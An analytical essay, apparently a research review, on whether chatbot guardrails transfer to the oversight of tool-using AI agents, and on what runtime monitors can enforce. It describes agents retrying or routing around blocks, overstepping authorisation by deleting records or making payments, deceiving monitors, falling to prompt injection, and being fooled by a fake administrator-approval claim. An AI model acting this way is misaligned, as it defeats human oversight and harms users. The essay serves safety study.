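# Do Product Guardrails Carry Over to the Oversight of More Capable AI Agents?

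## Product guardrails and what changes when the system acts

A product guardrail is any safeguard that a company places around an AI model it has shipped, separate from the model's training. Companies developed most of the familiar guardrails for chatbots, which reply to messages. Many of these companies now also sell agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a text interface for running commands on a computer), a browser or a database. Oversight of an agent consists of the arrangements that let people notice what it is doing and stop or correct it. Guardrails are the obvious starting point because companies already have years of experience running them.

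The line between chatbots and agents is blurry because both use external tools. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, with its agent, Codex, and found that in one week of June 2026 about 22% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool, compared with 60% of Codex turns. An agent differs from a chatbot in how much work a person hands over before looking at the result.

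There are three broad types of guardrails. One is the output filter, a classifier that checks what a model is about to say or do and can block it. If a parent asks a chatbot for a bedtime story and the reply describes a murder in detail, the filter labels it as graphic violence and the parent sees a short apology instead.

A scope restriction limits which data, tools, accounts or networks the system can reach. For example, a phone company's support bot might be able to open only the billing record of the customer who has logged in. The company will probably also tell the bot to turn away questions unrelated to phones. The first limit is stronger because the database enforces it whatever the model writes, while the second often depends on the model following an instruction.

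A feedback loop changes the model or its safeguards in response to user reactions, monitoring alerts and incidents. Suppose customers keep giving a thumbs-down to a support bot's answers about refunds. Staff read the conversations, find that the bot is quoting last year's policy, write correct answers and add them to the next round of training. The loop starts only after somebody has received a bad answer, which is tolerable for questions about refunds.

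### How a chat filter reaches a decision

Someone has to write a policy before a filter can apply it. Inan and colleagues, who introduced an early filter model in *Llama Guard* (2023), wrote that this requires a taxonomy of risks, which become the classes the filter can assign, and guidelines that separate acceptable from unacceptable content within each class. They offered their own taxonomy only as an example because companies had no common standard.

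The filter then scores a piece of text, sometimes with an image. OpenAI's moderation service, which developers can attach to their own products, returns an overall flag and a number between 0 and 1 for each of its categories, such as harassment, self-harm and graphic violence. The number is the classifier's confidence that the content belongs in the category and doesn't measure how much damage the content would do.

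The developer sets a threshold that turns the score into a decision. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a documentation page on connecting that service to NVIDIA's guardrail software, gives an example that refuses a message if the service flags it and applies a further check if the violence score is above 0.5. If the rule were to block replies above 0.5, the software would withhold one that scores 0.62 and let through one that scores 0.41, provided the general flag stays off. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy and to expect some recalibration when it upgrades the underlying model. It also warns that a good refusal can be flagged because it discusses the harmful subject.

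A filter can make two kinds of error. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous items it lets through. The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items it stops. An April 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum reports a false block in which the word "elimination" in a mathematics query drew flags for self-harm and violence. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous items but stops more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse, so improving both rates at once requires a better classifier.

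A company may settle on an acceptable false-block rate first, because customers notice false blocks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filters against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. In several tests, the researchers set the threshold so that a filter would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how well it withstood attack. Their final system ran silently alongside live traffic and flagged 0.05% of it, whereas the previous generation had refused 0.38%. Those figures include any correct catches, but because nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, they give a rough upper limit on the false-block rate.

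The miss rate is much harder to measure, because nobody knows how many dangerous exchanges the live traffic contains. Cunningham and colleagues relied on testers, who spent over 1,700 hours trying to break the final system. None found a single method that got answers to all eight forbidden questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. This is good evidence that the filter is hard to beat, but it can't be converted into a miss rate.

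One of their design changes is directly relevant to agents. The newer filters read each reply together with its prompt, instead of judging it in isolation as the older ones had. Testers then found serious holes about half as often per query. The counts were small (thirteen holes against two), so the ratio is rough, but the result suggests that even in chat a filter needs context to tell what a text is for.

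### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to diagnose and fix a nightly test run that keeps failing. The agent reads the error log, opens a dozen files, runs the tests again and concludes that stale database records are causing the failures. Reading the log, opening a file and running the tests are each tool calls, actions that the surrounding software carries out for the agent. The full sequence of steps on the task is the agent's trajectory.

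A tool call may have to pass a permission check, in which a person, a rule or a model decides whether it can run. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user approves each action by default, but in auto mode a model decides. The agent may also work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can affect.

Now the agent proposes a command that deletes the stale records. Nothing in the command counts as violent or hateful under a content policy. Whether it does harm depends on whether the database is a test copy or holds live customer accounts, and on whether "fix it" covered deleting anything. If it did not, the deletion is an overeager action, meaning a step taken to help the user that goes beyond what the user authorised.

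Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, draw the same distinction between harmful content, which a message expresses directly, and unsafe tool use, which depends on how an action fits the interaction that produced it. In their example, an agent asked to reconcile an invoice pays the right vendor the right amount, although the user had authorised only a review. They also tested three openly available filter models on pairs of trajectories that had the same messages and actions and differed only in the technical description of the tool the agent called. The filters' scores were no better than chance at separating the unsafe trajectory from the safe one, but were clearly better than chance on pairs that differed in harmful content.

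Some commercial filters do not receive the relevant information. OpenAI's moderation service checks the arguments an agent passes to a tool and the tool's output, but not the tool's name or description. An argument such as a customer number looks the same whether the tool displays the customer's account or closes it.

The second difference is that context builds up. By the time the agent reaches the database, it has read a dozen files, and any of them could contain a prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to redirect the agent). Earlier steps also affect whether a later step is harmful. Reading a password file and sending a message to an outside address may each be routine, but an agent that does both may be leaking passwords.

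*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) formalizes how a conversation can violate a policy even though a filter passes every turn. Let a session consist of turns t₁ to tₙ, and let g(tᵢ) be a risk score between 0 and 1 that the filter computes from turn i alone. The filter blocks a turn when its score reaches a threshold τ, so it misses a violation that builds up over the session while g(tᵢ) stays below τ at every turn. The paper proposes a second score, G, which also takes earlier turns into account and triggers an intervention when it reaches a separate threshold θ. The scheme fits tool calls just as well. For agents, the corresponding safeguard is trajectory-level monitoring, which judges where a whole sequence of actions is heading instead of judging each action alone.

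Their definition covers only cases in which the accumulated history reveals the risk, which limits its use for agents. If nothing in the trajectory indicates that the database is live, a monitor that reads every step will still miss the danger, and someone has to supply that fact from outside.

False blocks also matter more as tasks get longer. A filter that wrongly stops 0.05% of harmless items will hardly ever affect a chat user. If the same rate held for each tool call, and the errors were independent, a task of 200 calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one false block. At a rate of 0.38%, the chance would be 53%. A threshold that works well for chat can therefore interrupt agents too often, and the natural response, raising it, lets more dangerous actions through.

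Third, some actions are irreversible. A chatbot's bad advice usually has to pass through a person, who may decide against it, whereas the deletion takes effect when the command runs, and without a backup the records are gone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls made through the company's programming interface and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, with sending an email to a customer as the typical case. Claude classified the calls, and it often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Even at that rate, a 200-call task would include one or two irreversible actions if they were spread evenly. They surely are not, so some deployments will have almost none and others many.

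The last difference is in what happens after a safeguard blocks something. In a chat, the block ends the exchange, and any second attempt has to come from the user. An agent treats the block as one more result to take into account. If the permission check blocks the deletion, the agent may ask the developer what to do, give up on that part of the task, or look for another way to delete the records.

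OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of a sandbox, while a newer model, built to run for very long periods and later paused by the company, often kept trying. Repeated attempts make any imperfect check more likely to fail. If a filter misses 10% of attempts, seven independent tries give a better than even chance that at least one gets through. Real tries are not independent. The filter will probably refuse an identical command again, which lowers the odds of a miss, but an agent can use each refusal to adjust its next attempt, which raises them.

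### What "more capable" means

The worry about more capable agents combines several factors that can vary separately: how long a task the agent can handle, how persistent it is, how much it can access, and how skilled it is compared with the person reviewing its work.

The usual measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The time horizon measures how difficult the task is, not how long the agent runs; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added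 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

How far such results apply to ordinary work is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on the real tasks their models complete. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in the companies' figures. Benchmark horizons are therefore a poor guide to how much work an agent can safely do unsupervised. They are a better guide to what it might achieve on a well-defined technical problem, and getting past a technical barrier can be such a problem.

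The work people actually delegate to agents has grown quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026 about a quarter of sampled individual Codex users (25.6%) had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. OpenAI treats these time estimates as directional because a model produced them. Among OpenAI's own staff, the heaviest 1% of daily users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day by running several agents at once. Nobody can watch 60 hours of activity in a day, so these users cannot supervise every step, however skilled the agents are. Most use is on a much smaller scale. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in the months up to early 2026.

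Agents have gained wider access as people have delegated more to them. Codex began as a tool for programmers, but Johnston and colleagues found that people at OpenAI also used it for recruiting, sales and communication. Each new use tends to give the agent access to new accounts and files, so the same mistake can affect more of them.

Skill relative to the reviewer matters because much oversight assumes that the reviewer knows more than the system. The persistent model that OpenAI described had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and few people could review work at that level unaided. But the advantage is uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR also asked models to design new evaluations and grade philosophical arguments, its staff found none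 of the designs useful and the grading fell short of the human standard. An agent with these strengths and weaknesses may carry out a database migration faster and more accurately than its reviewer could, but be worse at judging whether anyone wanted it done.

### Three senses of "carry over"

People who disagree about whether guardrails carry over to agents often mean different things by "carry over". The coding task can illustrate each meaning.

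In the strictest sense, a guardrail transfers to agents if the same component works unchanged. For example, if an agent's database account can read but not delete, the database rejects a delete command whatever the agent's reasons, just as it would for a support bot or a new employee. A good record with chatbots is not enough to establish this kind of transfer, which requires testing the unmodified component on agents, including agents that try again after a refusal.

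A guardrail transfers after redesign if the idea works once engineers have rebuilt it. A filter that checks replies against a list of forbidden subjects does little to catch the deletion, but engineers could build one that compares each tool call with what the developer asked for. Vendors have already moved some checks in this direction. UiPath's *Guardrails*, documentation from a business automation company, describes checks on the inputs and outputs of individual tools as well as on the model's messages. A redesigned filter is in effect a new product, so engineers need to measure its error rates again.

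In the loosest sense, transfer as practice, only the organisational habit of monitoring, pausing and repairing carries over. Suppose the deletion goes through, and the company hears about it, suspends the agent, adds the case to its tests and releases a corrected version. None of the old components helped, but the company did what it had learned to do with chatbots. The deliberate form of this habit is iterative deployment, in which a company releases systems in stages and uses what it observes to improve safeguards before wider release.

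Evidence that guardrails carry over in one sense is weak evidence that they carry over in the others. When a company repairs its agent after an incident, it shows that its practice of monitoring and repair works, even though its original safeguards failed. Likewise, if a chat filter performs at chance on tool calls, that is strong evidence that the filter doesn't transfer as built, but very little evidence against monitoring and repair. That practice is less reassuring when an agent can do more damage before the repair, so irreversible actions matter more than their small share suggests.

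## Two arguments about learning from deployment, and what each predicts

Even if engineers have to rebuild every component for agents, the habit of monitoring, pausing and repairing may carry over, though people disagree about how much it is worth. Some argue that companies learn to oversee capable systems by running less capable ones and fixing what goes wrong, which builds the infrastructure that later oversight will need. Others argue that this practice creates false confidence, because it removes the failures people can see and reveals little about the rest. Much of the debate concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend, in systems far more capable than today's agents. The debate already matters because each new agent is more capable than the ones on which companies built their record.

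### The infrastructure argument

The argument has three premises:

1. No set of tests before release anticipates everything that happens in real use.
2. Failures appear first in small forms, while people can still notice and correct them.
3. Companies need logs, access control, incident response and the power to pause, however capable the system is.

It follows that companies should release systems in stages, and that the ones that do will already have much of what they need when more capable agents arrive.

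The premise about tests has good support. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe a sepsis prediction tool from the health-records company Epic. It looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is information that comes too late for an early warning. They also mention Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", which behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected more than a handful of turns. An agent's trajectory can be far longer than those conversations.

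There are two separate reasons to think failures start small. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives one based on how the technology develops. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so developers can make each one safe by learning from the one before.

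Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies instead on how organisations adopt technology. They argue that nobody gives a system consequential decisions until it has proved reliable in less critical work. In their example, someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with something important. This argument could still hold after a sudden jump in capability, provided that organisations stay cautious. Hospitals and airlines may be that cautious, but the argument is less convincing for coding agents, which people have given longer tasks and wider access within a few months.

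Narayanan and Kapoor take most of their controls from older fields. Computer security supplies least privilege, the rule that anyone using a system gets only the access the task requires. Safety engineering supplies fail-safes and circuit breakers, which stop operations automatically when some measure crosses a threshold. Stock exchanges adopted new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, so there is precedent for improving infrastructure after an incident with fast automated systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour making actions reversible. They are sceptical of having a person approve every action, since the reviewer tends to start approving actions without checking them, or the product loses out to a less safe one. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) extends the approach to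 public policy, favouring investment in resilience over restrictions on what companies can release.

Both versions have limits that their supporters acknowledge. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI, and they don't claim to know what would follow if it did.

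Critics have mostly attacked the idea of steady progress. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford. Trager said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and differ little, and doubted that OpenAI's releases would fit that description. Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, listed GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among several plausible past jumps, and expected future jumps at which existing precautions would stop working. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies.

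A dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019, shows another weakness. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI described the delay as disproportionate caution from a time when it expected a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, answered that releasing the model in stages and sharing lessons along the way was already iterative deployment. He feared that the new account shifted the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to hold a model back would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Mowshowitz agreed that the worry about GPT-2 proved unfounded, but thought the staged release was right because it tested the worry while OpenAI could still withdraw the model. On this view, which seems correct, iterative deployment is a safety method only if a company uses it partly to decide when to stop. A company that would never delay a release,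 whatever it found, might still learn from deployment, but it could not use those lessons to prevent a failure that it should have avoided by waiting.

### The false-confidence argument

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Companies patch the failures they can see and often leave the cause in place.
2. A good record with weak systems says little about strong ones.
3. Some failures allow no second try.

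If all three hold, a long run of successful repairs will make people overconfident, and they will discover the error only when it is too late to correct.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) states the premise about patches most fully. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, accepts that most engineering works by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. He thinks people will probably be fine if that loop works for AI, so the danger lies mainly in cases where it fails. In his main example, a software executive rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. Some developers fix bugs, but others stop their programs from reporting errors, so customers still have problems that the dashboard doesn't show.

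Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains a model towards answers people rate highly, creates the same incentive. It rewards a model for having no problems, but also for having problems that raters don't notice, even if nobody intends to conceal them. Suppose an agent has 100 faults and monitoring detects 80 of them. If retraining removes 40 of those and changes the other 40 so that monitoring no longer detects them, the number of detected faults falls to zero while 60 faults remain.

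The loop also breaks when people don't know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator, which works as promised, and never thinking to ask whether someone could turn it into a bomb. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run better but harmed people in ways that became clear only after decades of large-scale use. He also cites Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who pointed out that trial and error improves whatever people measure, such as reported crime, which can differ from what they want, such as less crime. Developers can easily count user complaints about an agent, but not its unauthorised actions.

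Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) makes most of the case for the other two premises. Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI risk, argues that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system capable of killing everyone if it is misaligned. They can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but if that try fails, nobody will be left to learn from it. Training has to happen at a safe level of capability, so whatever the system learns must then hold up under conditions that no one could test.

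He gives several reasons to expect trouble in that transition. Some problems may not exist in weaker systems at all, because a system with no realistic chance of escaping human control never has to choose whether to try. Others may return after an early patch. For example, training against a detector of bad reasoning produces some better reasoning and some bad reasoning that the detector misses. He also makes a rough estimate that if the tendency to look more aligned than it is emerges in a system about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, around half of the problems would first appear in systems that may already be disguising them.

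A clean record proves little even without deception. If an agent completes 10,000 independent tasks with no serious incident, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true incident rate is about 0.03% per task. A rate just under that bound would still produce nearly 300 incidents in a million tasks. The bound also applies only to the same agent doing the same sort of work, so a company that relies on the old record for a more capable successor with wider access has to argue separately that the two agents are alike.

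### What the replies concede

Christiano answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that there may be a critical try on which failure is final, but argues that developers can learn about alignment before it, because researchers can build small models of alignment failures and run ordinary experiments on them. He also doesn't expect one drastic leap from weak to strong systems, since developers can keep training as capability gradually rises.

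He also rejects the inference from deception. If researchers fail to solve deception, the later problems hardly matter, and if they solve it, they can go on to study the rest, so its place in the order has little effect on the overall odds. This argument holds as long as researchers can tell whether they have solved deception, but a deceptive system would make that difficult to tell.

Christiano agrees with the pessimists on the point that matters most for product guardrails. He expects that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. In his view, this makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific one only a little harder. A company will lose business if its agent deletes live customer records, but it might attract customers if its agent finishes sooner by quietly exceeding its authority.

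*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) answers Wentworth with a more hopeful scenario, in which developers have trained an AI of roughly human level to be corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and shutdown. Skilled and deeply suspicious staff watch it and study its internal workings. The essay estimates a 25% chance of disaster from a sudden jump in capability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what corrigibility requires. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. The essay presents the figures as thinking out loud, and independence is doubtful. If the failures tend to occur together, the chance of avoiding all three is higher. Still, even this defence of iteration implies that it will probably fail. It differs from Wentworth on whether anyone can know that in advance.

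Wentworth replied in the comments that training on outputs rewards a model for appearing to search its own reasoning for problems, which may be easier than actually searching it. The essay's author responded by comparing the problem to teaching algebra. A pupil who passes one test may be cheating, but solving harder questions, working alone in an empty room and writing an essay on the principles would each add evidence of understanding. Wentworth doubts that such evidence adds up in practice, because people who substitute an easy measure for a hard one usually misunderstand how the two are related. He grants that some fields make progress anyway, for instance where enough customers can recognise a bad product.

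Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about deception, which they call a "mere engineering problem". They argue that developers can examine a model's internals, that advances in AI help detect deception as well as carry it out, and that other defences remain if detection fails. How well those tools work is a factual question, and the answer may differ from one generation of models to the next.

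### When a better safety score reflects skill

False confidence can also come from how safety is measured. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) with general capability across dozens of models. Many safety scores correlated strongly with capability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

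Incident rates for agents can cause the same confusion. Suppose a new model deletes the wrong records less often because it is better at reading database structures. The company can fairly say that its users are safer. But the improvement isn't evidence that the agent will accept a refusal, and greater skill might make it better at getting around one.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, models judge whether recorded trajectories are unsafe. The researchers compared model rankings using a correlation that runs from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (identical order). On R-Judge, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe trajectories had a correlation of +0.71 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe trajectories that a model correctly cleared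 had a correlation of only +0.16. So whether a benchmark tracks capability can depend on how it is scored.

A worse problem with R-Judge's headline score, F1, is that a model can beat some others just by answering "unsafe" every time. F1 combines the share of unsafe trajectories a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the trajectories is unsafe, such a model scores 2π/(1+π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so it would score 0.69. That is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, though all five could tell safe from unsafe to some degree.

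More capable models don't always get higher safety scores, either. In the same study, models with more general knowledge tended to do better on customer-service tasks (+0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). These numbers are tentative, because an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks was −0.64 with seven models and vanished with 18. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a reason to expect some negative relationships: GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help with weapon designs that GPT-2 couldn't.

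*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability rank models consistently, while those for the same safety concept do not. The study allows that this may be because safety has many parts. More encouragingly, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains would predict. These findings don't support a general claim that agent-safety scores only measure capability. They do mean that a rising score is weak evidence of safety until someone shows what it measures and how much of the rise comes from capability.

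### Which premises carry the weight

The infrastructure argument depends mainly on the premise that failures start small. Its premise about tests is probably true but can also count against the conclusion. Deployment is a limited sample too, so if no test suite predicts what happens in real use, a year of real use may not predict what the next model does. The premise about controls shows that companies need them, not that they will be enough.

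Repeated serious failures with no smaller precursors, at companies that were looking for precursors, would refute the premise that failures start small, but a single serious failure would not. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model fits the premise so far because, while only some of its own staff had access, the company found behaviour that its tests had missed. Mowshowitz separates closed deployment from public release because a company has far better options in a closed deployment if something goes wrong. Success in closed deployment is therefore limited support for relying on public release.

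The crucial premise of the false-confidence argument depends on how strong a conclusion someone wants to draw. The claim that today's agents can teach us nothing useful about far more capable ones requires a sharp break between them, which Christiano's reply makes hard to defend. The more modest claim, that a good record overstates safety, requires only that patches hide faults or fix them narrowly. Repairs that kept working on new cases and new models would refute it. The premise about second tries makes being wrong more serious, but it doesn't show that the record overstates safety.

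Real examples of patches that leave the cause in place are harder to establish than the theory suggests. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* (2026), a forum post, blames three of the company's failures on training for surface behaviour. One is GPT-4o's flattery of users, which the post attributes to training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The writer later added a note telling readers to discount the argument, after wrongly predicting that Anthropic's Claude was better in this respect. Commenters also disputed one of the three cases. The flattery still shows that a feedback loop can create a fault, but it was visible enough for OpenAI to withdraw the update, as the infrastructure argument predicts.

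The dispute is testable only where each side says beforehand what it expects, because both can explain away almost any result afterwards. Supporters of deployment can count a failure they caught as proof that the approach works and a failure they missed as a lesson. Sceptics can dismiss any successful repair by saying that the dangerous systems haven't arrived yet.

### Five predictions

Neither side has published forecasts in this form, but their premises imply different answers to the following questions. None of the answers would settle whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure.

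1. Do fixes hold on unseen cases? After a repair, testers can try the same kind of failure with different tools, wording and routes. The infrastructure argument predicts that failures will fall about as much on these cases as on the ones that prompted the repair. The false-confidence argument predicts a much smaller fall, or the same behaviour in another form.

2. Does each step in capability bring new kinds of failure? If failures start small, most serious incidents with a new model should be larger or more frequent versions of something already in the logs. If weak systems are a poor guide, many should have no precedent. Someone has to fix the categories before the release, because a broad enough description makes any failure look familiar.

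3. Do independent counts agree with the company's own? Outside auditors can search a sample of trajectories for incidents or plant known failures to see whether monitoring finds them. Under the infrastructure argument, the gap between the two counts should narrow as monitoring matures. Under the false-confidence argument, the company's count should fall faster than the auditors' count.

4. Do better guardrails help when the model stays the same? Engineers can run the old and new guardrails with both the old and new models, which gives four combinations. Accumulated experience should make the new guardrails better with either model. If the progress is mostly skill, incidents will fall when the model changes and barely move when the guardrails do. If engineers have tuned the guardrails to the old model's habits, their advantage will shrink with the new one.

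5. Does bad evidence ever stop a release? Companies that learn from deployment should sometimes delay a model, narrow its access or withdraw it when doing so is expensive. If commercial pressure wins, as Brundage and Christiano fear in different ways, companies will usually patch the visible problem and keep to the schedule, or revise the standard that the model failed to meet. A pause counts for more if the company wrote down beforehand what would trigger it.

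## Theory: what a check on running software can enforce

Experience can improve a guardrail, but it cannot remove the limits that come from the kind of check a company uses. A permission check has to decide whether to allow each tool call before the call runs, using only what has happened so far. Computer scientists worked out what this kind of check can enforce on ordinary programs long before companies began selling agents.

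### Rules that a monitor can enforce by halting

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it if the next step would break a rule. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it reaches a step after which nothing the program does could make the run acceptable. Formally, if a run σ breaks the rule, then for some number i, every run that starts with the first i steps of σ breaks it too.

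One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A coding agent, for instance, might be barred from sending anything to an outside address once it has opened a file of passwords. The monitor needs to record only whether the agent has opened the file.

One rule that isn't a safety property is that every customer whose card the agent charges must eventually get a receipt. If the agent has charged a card and sent no receipt, it hasn't broken the rule yet, because it could still send one. A monitor can forbid the agent from doing anything else until it sends the receipt, but the agent can comply by doing nothing. Adding a deadline in seconds makes the rule a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it, because the deadline can pass while the agent is halted. Much of what users want from an agent requires it to finish something, and a check that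 can only stop actions can't make that happen.

Rules about information flow fail for a different reason. Suppose a support agent must never let one customer's data influence its reply to another. Whether a reply breaks this rule depends on what the agent would have written if the other customer's data had been different, which a single run doesn't show. Companies can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as denying the agent all access to other customers' records, but this also blocks some harmless uses.

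*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested how well language models detect data leaks when used as monitors. If half the replies leak data, a monitor that reads one reply at a time can have an accuracy of at most ½ + ½TV, where TV is the total variation distance between leaking and clean replies. TV is 0 when the two kinds of reply have the same statistical distribution and 1 when they never overlap. At 0, no monitor can do better than chance. At 1, where a leak might put a blood type in place of a delivery address, a 20-line program scored 100%, while nine language models averaged 60.9%. Telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind for its field closed most of the gap with the program.

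When the leaked value looked plausible, instructions alone didn't help. Monitors told to imagine a second run with different customer data scored 50.4%, while those given a real second run and a rule for comparing the two scored 90.0%. The models tested went up to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer ones may use more of the available evidence, but the upper bound applies to them too.

Even for rules that a monitor can enforce in principle, Schneider's result assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. An agent with a shell can often send a message in several ways, so a rule that covers only the email tool doesn't enforce a ban on sending messages.

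*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows that no general procedure can prove in advance, for every agent, whether it will stay within its permissions, so a company can't rely on one to replace monitoring. The paper's example is an agent instructed to simulate a program and delete the root directory if the program finishes. A verifier that always classified such agents correctly could also determine whether any given program finishes, which is known to be impossible. This result doesn't rule out proofs about particular agents. It also doesn't prevent monitoring, because a monitor only has to refuse the deletion when the agent proposes it.

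### When a model has to make the judgement

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to agents, whose actions may be irreversible and whose rules may contain conditions that only a fallible model can assess. Ray begins with conditions that software can check exactly. A gate is sound if it never lets a violation take effect, and transparent if it never alters a compliant run. A gate can be both only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise every sequence that still complies.

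A daily cap on transfers passes this test. The gate keeps a running total s for each recipient and refuses a transfer of v if s + v exceeds the cap c. The answer depends only on the sum, however often the agent tries. Ray also shows that software can always determine whether a rulebook made of caps and similar limits would ever block anything. No general procedure can determine this if the rules can use two counters that go down as well as up.

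The rule "Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" is harder to enforce, because a model has to judge what counts as personal data. Let β be the judge's miss rate and roc(β) the lowest false-block rate achievable at that miss rate with the information available. Ray proves that no threshold, combination of judges or other wrapper using the same information can achieve a false-block rate below roc(β) at that miss rate. A company can accept more misses in exchange for fewer false blocks, or the reverse, but if it already makes the best use of the information, it can lower both rates only by supplying more information.

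Ray showed the value of context with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In one member of each pair the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, which had no authority to give instructions. A judge that received only the action could do no better than chance. With the context, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked the unauthorised member as riskier in 96.7% of pairs (counting ties as half), but a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 56.1%, so context helps only if the judge can use it.

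The theory also allows a guarantee for whole tasks. Suppose a company wants to keep the chance of any violation below δ during a task of at most H steps. It can collect examples of dangerous actions, score them with the judge and set the threshold so that the expected miss rate is at most δ/H. The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, provided the dangerous actions in deployment come from the same population as the examples. It holds only on average over the sets of examples the company might have collected, so the threshold from a particular set may do worse.

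For a 5% risk over 250 steps, the miss rate per step can be at most 0.02%, and Ray's procedure needs at least 4,999 dangerous examples to set a threshold that lets any action through. With fewer, it blocks every action, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the agent useless. This happened with all 23 judges in Ray's experiments at a 5% target for a single action, because only 35 violations were available and half went to testing. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids dividing the allowed risk by the number of steps, H, but the recorded tasks must then resemble those in deployment.

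An attacker can break the guarantee by changing the text the judge reads. If an attack raises the miss rate by at most η at any threshold, the bound rises from δ to δ + Hη. Over H = 250 steps, an η of 0.1 percentage points adds 25 percentage points to the bound. When Ray appended a short claim of administrator approval to each violation, the miss rates of eight of the 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points at a fixed threshold. This attack does not affect a transfer cap, because the cap does not depend on such claims.

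### Error rates over a long task

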